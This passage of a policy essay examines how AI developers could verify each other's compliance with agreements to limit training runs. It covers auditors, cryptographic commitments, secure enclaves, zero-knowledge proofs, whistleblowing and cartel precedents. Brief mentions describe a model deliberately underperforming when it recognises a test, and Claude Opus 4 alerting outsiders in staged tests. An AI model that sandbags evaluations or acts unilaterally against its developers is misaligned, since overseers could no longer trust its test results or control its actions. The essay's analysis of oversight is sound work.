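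The simplest method is the weekly check of job records suggested earlier. If two developers agree to start no run above 10^26 FLOP before 15 January, an engineer who has promised secrecy can read both companies' records and, every Monday, tell each only whether the other has started such a run. This costs a few salaries and works for a model of any size. The engineer can also notice things that nobody thought to ask about, such as a supposed test that ran on 50,000 chips for three weeks.

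Both companies have to trust the engineer to be honest and competent, and not to pass on what she remembers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported two safeguards under discussion to prevent such leaks by embedded evaluators. One was to have laboratory employees watch the evaluators work, though staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening. The other was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would make it harder to apply the same judgment to both.

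Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. A rival that could choose a new question each week might first ask whether a run exceeded 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then halve the remaining range with every further question. Ten answers would narrow the run's compute to about a thousandth of the original range. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance.

### Committing to a record now and opening it later

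The engineer may read the records long after the events they describe, and by then the developer could have changed them. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The developer publishes a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and reveals the record behind it only if someone challenges it:

1. Every Monday the developer puts the past week's job records in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the hash of the file.
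2. In February a rival suspects that a large run began on 3 January.
3. The developer gives the engineer the file for that week, including the random number.
4. The engineer recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the developer has not changed the file, and she can look for the run.

Adding a random number to a file before hashing it prevents rivals from guessing the contents. If the file contained only a planned start date, a rival could hash all 365 dates in the year and see which one matched the published hash.

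A developer can prove that a record belongs to a file without revealing the rest of the file. It first hashes the records in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it publishes. For a file of a million records, the proof then consists of the record and 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes.

Cryptographic commitments take little computation. A single processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so hashing even a 2-terabyte model takes about half an hour. But a developer can commit to false records, so the rival still has to trust that the records were accurate and complete, and that the developer did not publish several versions to choose from later. Allowing only one hash a week, in an agreed format, would deal with the last problem. A cheater would also have to decide what to falsify by each week's deadline, before it knew what its rivals might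 discover.

### Running an agreed test on a hidden model

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The industry calls this confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest it for testing models that a developer wants to keep secret. Suppose two developers promise not to use any model internally if its log-perplexity on a secret set of texts falls below an agreed level. The check could work like this:

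1. Both companies read the test program and approve it.
2. The enclave loads the program and signs its hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both companies check the signature.
3. The developer sends the model's weights and the rival sends the texts, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program calculates the score and releases only a signed statement that the model is above or below the limit.

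The developer never sees the texts, and the rival never sees the model. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the principle by running private data from several organisations through code that all sides had inspected. He thinks the industry could use this approach at scale today.

The protected mode adds little computing time. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's H100 in 2024, it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent and barely slowed the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably much larger and have to run across many chips, so the connections between the chips need protection too. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those connections.

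The rival also needs to know that the developer loaded the right model rather than a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights in the enclave are the same as those in training or deployment, which the developer could show with matching hashes. But even the right model might do badly on purpose if it recognised the test.

The rival must also trust the chip that signs the result. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With such a key, the owner of a machine could forge a signed result, and the researchers showed that the forgery could also defeat Nvidia's protection. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre.

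Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough to protect commercial models, though not state secrets. That seems right for keeping a model's weights from a competitor, which normally has no physical access to the machine. Confidential computing gives the competitor less assurance that the result of a compliance check is genuine.

### Proving a statement without showing the records

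A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip or person. One building block is a commitment that a checker can add to others. In a toy version, a developer commits to a number x by choosing a random number r, calculating 4^x × 9^r and publishing the remainder after division by 23.

1. The developer ran two jobs, which used 2 and 3 units of compute. It picks 5 and 2 as its random numbers and publishes 13 and 9.
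2. A rival multiplies the published numbers. 13 × 9 is 117, which leaves a remainder of 2.
3. The developer reveals only the two totals, 5 units of compute and 7 for the random numbers.
4. The rival calculates 4^5 × 9^7, which also leaves a remainder of 2, so the total is correct.

The rival learns that the jobs used a total of 5 units, but not whether they used 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone could break this version by trial and error, so real systems use far larger numbers. The developer can add a range proof to show that the total is under a limit without revealing the total. It can also show that no entry is negative, since a negative entry would hide compute. Such a proof can be smaller than a kilobyte.

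Proofs about a list of jobs take little computation, but proofs about the models take much more. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM could prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed an input correctly, but generating the proof took up to 15 minutes. zkGPT, published in 2025, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a proof for one input to a model with a trillion parameters would take up to about 19 hours.

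Training is much harder to prove. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

A proof of this kind shows that the developer calculated correctly from the numbers it committed to, but not that it included every job.

### Whose hardware records the facts?

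Rivals would trust the list of jobs more if the chips produced and signed it, but then they would have to trust the chips. Nvidia makes most of them and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google designs its own and also rents them to Anthropic. If a Google chip signed the evidence that Google had kept a promise, Anthropic would still have to trust Google. A developer would also hesitate to install a rival's device next to its most valuable model.

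Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads. They developed an instrument that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or a red light. The host country fears that such an instrument might store the measurements, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical instruments, use one at random and let the inspectors take others apart. If the host rigs one of ten instruments, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it, and rigging more makes discovery more likely. This remedy is harder to apply to AI chips, where a change could be hidden among tens of billions of transistors.

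Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A developer's own hardware would produce cryptographic commitments to its data as it works. Later the developer would bring the data to the neutral site, where a program would check it against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. They would also install single-purpose verification hardware in the developers' data centres. All of this would still need to be built.

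Another idea, still at the design stage, avoids sharing electronics. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable leaving a data centre would copy the traffic to the inspectors' computer. This computer could send out only hashes, which the developer could check against its own copy of the traffic. The inspectors would later pick answers at random and have the developer reproduce them in a sealed room. If 300 such checks all succeeded, the inspectors could be 95 percent sure that less than 1 percent of the traffic broke the rules. The design would suit inference better than training, which produces few separate answers to check.

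### Who could be the intermediary?

Most of these methods need someone both sides trust to open records, approve test programs or oversee equipment. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It already works with the main developers, but they are also its members, so it would be checking the companies that run it.

Government institutes do not depend on the developers for money. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models and took part in the enclave demonstration, and its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models. But companies may worry about who else in government would see their secrets.

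An accounting firm would know how to keep competing clients' figures apart, and it could lose its reputation and face lawsuits if it leaked them. Such firms have held rivals' secret figures before, including for cartels. They know much less about training runs, and would probably have to hire engineers to read the records.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards organisation in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year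 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The planned standards authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The reports she relays do not specify what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules.

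According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would certify independent auditors and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. Rivals have so far lacked a shared definition of compliance. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the testing that frontier models now need. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, so the body could not initially reassure anyone about them.

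Several intermediaries could split the work. An accounting firm could compare the job records with the published hashes, and a government institute could run tests that contain dangerous knowledge. The standards body could write the definitions without seeing any company's secrets.

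## Would employees report a broken commitment?

The accountants, government institutes and standards bodies that could act as intermediaries would all work from records the developer supplies. A developer can leave a secret training run out of those records, but the staff who carried it out would know about it. Someone has to find the chips, prepare the data, restart the job when machines fail and test the finished model. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models credits several hundred contributors, though many had no part in pre-training.

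If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability p during a quarter, the chance that at least one reports it that quarter is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each person reports | 10 people know | 50 know | 200 know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

In the earlier calculation, rivals needed an 11 percent chance of catching a cheater each quarter in a patient industry and a 67 percent chance near the end of a race. If each person who knows about the cheating has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, 12 such people are enough in the first case and 110 in the second.

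### What weakens the numbers

A developer can keep the number of potential reporters small by dividing the work. If 200 people contribute to a forbidden run but 180 of them believe it is permitted, only 20 can report it, and the chance of a report falls from 87 to 18 percent. Some of the 180 may have seen all the evidence they needed but not know what the developer promised.

The developer also chooses who joins the project. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed July's letter on pacing AI development, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier laboratories (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). At 9 percent, a randomly chosen team of 50 would almost certainly include a signatory. But the signatures are public, so a developer that wanted to hide a violation could keep signatories off the team.

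The formula also assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues often don't. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the staff think the promise is foolish and nobody would report a violation, and a 50 percent chance that each would report with probability 2 percent. The average probability of reporting is still 1 percent, but 200 people now expose the violation only 49 percent of the time, and no number of extra witnesses can raise that above 50 percent. OpenAI's staff showed this kind of unity in November 2023, when 95 percent of them signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Four who apparently did not sign had all left by the following May.

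People may also hold back because they expect someone else to speak. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this. Each witness gains b if the violation is exposed and loses c, which is less than b, by reporting. A witness who reports gets b − c, and one who stays quiet gets b only if somebody else reports. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay quiet is c/b, and the chance that nobody reports is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)) with n witnesses. If c is half of b, the chance of exposure falls from 75 percent with two witnesses to 54 percent with ten and 50 percent with a hundred. Cutting c to a tenth of b raises the chance with a hundred witnesses to 90 percent, so protecting the people who report may help more than increasing the number who know.

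AI agents could make n, the number of people who must know about a run, much smaller still, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If only five people had to know, and each had a 1 percent chance of exposing the run (p = 1 percent), the chance of exposure would be about 5 percent. An agent might object, and in Anthropic's tests in 2025 Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert outsiders to staged wrongdoing. But the developer trains its agents and decides what tools they have, so a rival could not count on them to object. An inspector could still read the agents' logs, if the developer kept them.

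### How often do employees expose wrongdoing elsewhere?

The best evidence on how often employees speak up comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent.

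That sample contains only frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds normally surface. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought closer scrutiny to all its former clients. Together, the two results suggest that employees expose fewer than 6 percent of frauds at large companies. AI staff may be more willing to speak, since many joined their companies because they worry about the technology. But they would have less time, because a fraud can last for years and a training run for months.

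*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a far lower rate of about four leaks a year for every million people involved, based on three secrets that eventually came out, including the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. At that rate, 200 people would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a violation within a year. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and Snowden faced criminal charges, so the rate for AI staff is probably higher.

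Employees have good reason to keep quiet. In 82 percent of the fraud cases with a named employee, that employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their job.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report wrongdoing. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their staff can often claim this reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, but 14 percent in other industries. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied court rulings that made these rewards more or less attractive. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests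 that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

A reward for exposing a secret training run would have to compete with an engineer's shares in the company, which can be worth millions. The reward also couldn't come from a government fine, because breaking a private promise doesn't incur one. The parties could instead pay it from the deposit described earlier. If each developer put up $100 million, a tenth of one deposit would give the person who exposed a violation $10 million.

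### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI's departing staff used to have a financial incentive to stay silent. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have offered Kokotajlo little protection.

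In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Such an organisation would resemble the common auditor that a deal between rivals would need.

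The signatories also doubted that companies could police themselves, and they had some grounds for this at OpenAI. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's dismissal had given staff no confidential way to share what they knew.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It says OpenAI suspected a leak after a press report on 1 September that its new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear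 in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies being the source of the leak.

Each researcher gave a different account of the reason:

- **Korbak** had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported.
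- **Balesni** wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- **Wang** said OpenAI blamed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

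OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the note in full). The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

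OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in finding out who leaked the design of its best model, and OpenAI may also have had reasons that it cannot lawfully or decently make public. But colleagues deciding whether to talk to an auditor will act on what they believe happened. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva (2026). The dismissals probably lowered p in the formula, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

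The dispute involved something very similar to a broken promise to a competitor, though none of the three accused OpenAI of breaking one. In August, Balesni and others had proposed inside OpenAI that AI companies agree not to develop designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. An auditor checking such an agreement would have to know about the designs, which OpenAI guards closely and Anthropic keeps even from METR. If the two companies had made this agreement in September, an engineer at either who saw a forbidden design would have had no approved way to tell an outside auditor.

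Employees have also warned their own managers without result. In a letter to Altman on 29 October, twenty House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Competitors learned of the problem only after the attack.

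### What the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learned of the matter through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel, or an authority such as the EU's AI Office |
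| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger, security lapses | Regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who keeps a pre-training run going would probably not qualify, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. Large developers must give staff who do qualify an anonymous internal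 reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

In the EU, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. If a worker reports a breach and then loses her job, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel too, but European employment law would probably not protect her job.

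Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025. He tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees would not need to prove that anyone had broken a law, only to have reported in good faith, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill would protect employees who report but would not reward them. Grassley's argument for it is that restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going even to Congress (Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

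All of these rules could fail to cover a broken promise between competitors. Suppose two developers agree not to start a training run above 10^26 FLOP before 15 January, and one developer starts such a run on 3 January. The early start breaks no statute and, if the developer guards the model well, may endanger nobody. An engineer who reports it to the attorney general might therefore have no protection. If she told the competitor instead, she would break her confidentiality agreement, and the competitor could be liable for acquiring a trade secret.

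Developers could bring some promises under existing laws. Under SB 53, a shared limit written into a large developer's published framework would become a legal duty while it stayed there. An employee who knew that a company had made a false statement to investors, for instance about delaying a training run, could go to the SEC, which pays 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. But the attorney general and the SEC have no duty to tell competitors what they learn, and competitors need to know within weeks.

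### What a shared commitment could add

The simplest addition is to send the terms of the commitment to everyone who could see a violation. The 180 engineers in the earlier example would then know that a run of that size was forbidden, which raises n without revealing any new secrets.

Each company could also promise its staff in writing that they may tell a common auditor about a suspected violation without asking permission or informing a manager first. This would go beyond OpenAI's current terms for its assessors. In their letter, the three researchers made a related request for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An approved channel would also have prevented the argument over Signal.

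A reporter would need to give only the name of a cluster and a date for the auditor to open the right job records and check them. If the auditor already examines a batch of records every week, it can add the suspicious job to the next batch without the company learning that anyone had spoken. The reporting line should not run through company laptops or accounts, for the reason Balesni's colleagues gave.

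Protection is harder to guarantee, because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. The deal could let the auditor examine the evidence whenever a company dismisses someone who has used the line, and treat retaliation as a violation in itself. Under that rule, a neutral auditor could have read OpenAI's file on the three researchers and told the other companies whether it justified dismissing them, without publishing anything about the researchers' private lives.

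Staff who leave are especially useful sources because they have less to lose by reporting a broken commitment. The auditor could offer a confidential interview to everyone who leaves a training team, and the companies could waive any right to enforce exit agreements over what is said in the interview.

### Asking everyone to sign

A reporting line works only if someone decides to use it. Regular signed statements, a form of attestation, require employees to decide by a fixed date whether to disclose what they know. Every quarter, for example, staff with access to the large clusters might sign a sentence such as "I know of no training run above 10^26 FLOP since 1 October, and nobody has asked me to conceal one." Anyone who knew of such a run could then no longer stay quiet out of caution without lying or refusing to sign.

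Many employees who would never volunteer a report would probably refuse to sign a false statement. If each of 50 people who know of a broken commitment has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given quarter but a 5 percent chance of refusing to sign, asking for signatures raises the chance of at least one signal that quarter from 39 to 92 percent. These rates are guesses, and nobody has tried this with AI developers. The nearest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company to certify its accounts personally and makes wilful false certification punishable by prison. Many companies then collect similar signatures from managers lower down.

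A developer could undermine the process by choosing who signs, so the auditor should draw the names from the clusters' access lists. Employees should also send their answers straight to the auditor, because refusing to sign where a manager can see it could hurt an employee almost as much as making a public accusation. Signing a false statement on a private form would usually lead only to dismissal or a lawsuit, but lying in a statement to a government body could be a federal crime.

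Some people will refuse to sign for innocent reasons, perhaps because they are unsure how to count the compute or because a lawyer advised against it. If 2 percent of 200 honest employees refuse, the auditor receives four refusals every quarter from a company that has done nothing wrong. The auditor would have to ask each of them why, which is manageable for four people but not for forty.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

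False reports are a serious problem because far more people can make one than can make a true one. Suppose rivals see a 5 percent chance that a developer is cheating this quarter, and that 50 of its 1,000 employees would know. If it is cheating, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of the 50 reports it. But any of the 1,000 can mistake a test for a forbidden run or make up a violation out of anger. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a false report in a given quarter, an honest developer faces one in about 10 percent of quarters. A report therefore raises the rivals' estimate of the chance of cheating only from 5 to about 20 percent.

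Rivals that abandoned the deal after every report would usually be punishing an honest company. A report is much more useful as a reason to audit the company's records. If the auditor finds 90 percent of real violations and wrongly condemns an honest company 1 percent of the time, the probability that the company cheated rises to about 96 percent when the auditor confirms the report.

Rewards also create risks. An employee might wait for a small violation to grow before reporting it, or start a forbidden run in order to expose it. A competitor might pay someone to make an accusation that forces an inspection at an awkward moment. The EU's rule would be a reasonable model. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if they were wrong, and allows penalties for those who knowingly lied. The auditor could also pay only for violations that it confirms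 from records the reporter did not control.

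## How have cartels caught members who cheat?

Price-fixing cartels have long dealt with hidden records and false accusations. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high, often by limiting how much each one sells. All the members earn more if everyone complies, but each could earn even more by secretly selling extra at a slightly lower price. Because most countries ban cartels, members cannot sue one another for cheating. AI developers that agreed to hold back would face the same temptation, and no contract links their promises today. The evidence on cartels is unusually good because courts and competition authorities have obtained their internal records.

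### Inferring a price cut from lost customers

The economist George Stigler was the first to treat policing a cartel as a problem of information. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he explains that a member that secretly cuts its price will deny it, and that buyers are unreliable witnesses because they invent lower offers to see whether other sellers will match them. But a price cut is useless unless it wins business, so the other members can look for cheating by watching where customers go.

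Customers also switch firms for reasons other than cheating. A firm with 100 regular customers, each 90 percent likely to come back, will lose ten on average, with a standard deviation of three. Losing 13 would be unremarkable, but losing 20 would be reason to suspect cheating. A careful cheater can keep each rival's losses within the normal variation. In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms share 100 customers, and a cheater can raise its sales by about 50 percent before any one rival has grounds for suspicion. If the other nine pool their information, it can gain only about 29 percent.

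A cartel that makes many sales can also detect small but persistent cheating, because bad luck becomes a less likely explanation as observations accumulate. *Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 30 percent of rounds. With a fair die, the player has about an 8 percent chance of losing 40 percent of 50 rounds and about a 2 percent chance of losing 40 percent of 100 rounds. Losing 40 percent of 1,000 rounds almost never happens.

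Stigler thought the best way to prevent cheating was to give each member a quota, inspect its output and move money from members above their quotas to members below them. Members then earn nothing from extra sales, so they have no reason to cut prices. Legal cartels used this method widely, but it leaves records that prosecutors can use to convict an illegal cartel.

### Why honest firms may have to punish each other

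*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a member sells too much, but also when demand is weak. The members agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete for a while. Cheating is unprofitable because it makes such a price war more likely.

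In the model nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members know this but still have to start the price war, because if they ignored low prices, any of them could cheat without being punished.

In the earlier calculation for a patient industry, a developer earned 3 per quarter when everyone complied, 5 when it cheated and 1 when everyone raced. Suppose that cheating triggers an alarm half the time and that a quarter in which everyone complies triggers one 10 percent of the time. To deter cheating, the developers would have to race for five quarters after each alarm. Even if nobody cheated, an alarm would come after ten quarters of compliance on average, so the developers would spend a third of their time racing.

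Reducing false alarms can prevent more racing than catching more cheaters. If better monitoring caught every cheater but still raised as many false alarms, the developers would race about 17 percent of the time. If it caught only half the cheaters but cut false alarms to 1 percent, they would race about 3 percent of the time.

### Getting firms to report their own sales

In many recent cartels the members could not even see prices, because each seller negotiated privately with industrial buyers. They simply told each other how much they had sold. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, explain why members might tell the truth. In their model:

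1. Each firm reports its sales.
2. It pays the other members a fixed amount for every unit it reports.
3. The cartel may then collapse, and the chance of this is higher when the reported total is lower.

The payments remove the reason to undercut. With five firms and a payment of 10 cents a pound, a firm that takes a pound of sales from the others pays 10 cents and loses the 2.5 cents it would have received, so the sale costs it an extra 12.5 cents.

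A firm could save money by reporting too little, but that would lower the reported total and put its future profits at risk. Reporting too much is also risky, because the cartel is more likely to collapse if the total exceeds the most the market could have bought.

Honest reports are also low when demand is low, so a cartel whose members all report honestly sometimes collapses too. If demand varies a lot, this happens so often that the cartel isn't worth having. Under simple assumptions, a cartel of three firms is worth having only if demand in the best month is at most three times demand in the worst, and a cartel of four only if it is at most twice. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that real cartels discussed what would make them collapse, so that part of the model is largely an assumption.

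Cartel members find it much harder to lie about their sales if everyone knows how much the whole market bought, because their reports have to add up to that total. If the reports don't add up, the members know that someone lied, but not who.

### What real cartels did

The payments in the model resemble those in several cartels that Harrington and Skrzypacz describe, mostly from European Commission decisions:

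| Cartel | How members checked sales or output | What happened to members over quota |
|---|---|---|
| International steel agreement, 1926 | Monthly production figures for each country | Paid $4 per excess ton into a fund, which paid $2 for each ton short of quota |
| Lysine (an animal feed additive), early 1990s to 1995 | Monthly reports to a manager at the Japanese producer Ajinomoto | Had to buy lysine from members under quota |
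| Citric acid, 1991 to 1995 | Monthly reports to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, with checks by Swiss auditors | Had to buy from members under quota the next year |
| Vitamins, 1990s | Quarterly meetings to compare market shares with quotas | Compensated the others, based on reported sales |

The purchases worked like payments but drew little suspicion, because producers in these markets often bought from each other anyway. After a meeting in November 1991, for example, the citric acid producer Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM).

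Some cartel members lied about their numbers. The Korean lysine producer Cheil admitted giving the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose own manager compiled the monthly "scorecards", hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5 percent of its 1992 quota. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Hoffmann-La Roche had a different advantage, because it added its own sales figure after seeing everyone else's. AI developers could remove this advantage if each published a hash of its records before anyone opened them.

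The cartels still largely succeeded. The citric acid cartel's output stayed very close to its plan. Members of a carbonless copying paper cartel exchanged accurate figures, as a later comparison with their actual sales confirmed.

The organic peroxides cartel, which began in 1971, used outside firms to monitor its members. Fides, a Swiss trust company, and later its successor AC-Treuhand organised meetings, collected and checked the producers' sales figures, and calculated how far each had deviated from its quota. AC-Treuhand kept the original agreement on its own premises, and it refunded travel costs so that the trips would not appear in the producers' accounts. It was a trusted intermediary in the sense used earlier, and because it served the whole group, it had less reason to favour one producer than an auditor hired only by that producer would. The European Commission later fined AC-Treuhand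 €1,000, a symbolic amount, for its part in the cartel.

### Discussing a breach before retaliating

The most detailed record of members judging each other comes from the Sugar Institute, an association that fourteen American refiners founded in December 1927. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on more than 500 pages of notes on the institute's meetings, written by Louis Placé, an executive at one of the refiners. The notes are very candid because Placé wrote them for only about six colleagues.

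The Institute required refiners to announce their prices publicly and banned or regulated almost anything that could disguise a discount, but it did not fix prices or market shares. A refiner could sell good sugar cheaply by invoicing it as water-damaged, for instance, so the Institute required members to report the details of every sale of damaged sugar. It kept adding rules as refiners found new ways to hide discounts. The gap between price and cost more than doubled as a share of the price.

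When one refiner suspected another of cheating, it usually raised the matter at a weekly meeting before retaliating. In March 1929 a refiner called American accused another, Federal, of secretly cutting prices by loading barges free of charge. Federal replied that this was what "free on board" meant. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale to a broker. Placé examined it and decided that it reflected only a bookkeeping method, and the Institute told all the refiners about the mistake.

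Discussing a suspected breach before retaliating could reveal an honest misunderstanding. It also protected the accuser, because a refiner that retaliated alone might look like a cheater itself.

When a refiner cheated, the others rarely started a price war. They usually did nothing more if it stopped, and tended to match the cheating if it continued, for example by cutting their rail charges to the same level. All refiners had to report their undelivered orders every week, which showed who was likely to deliver late, and for a time everyone was allowed to take as long as the slowest refiner. Refiners went further only in the South. One threatened to ask for all the rules to be suspended in Texas, where cheating was widespread, and the Institute agreed to suspend its rules so that members could compete with Hershey, a Cuban refiner outside the group.

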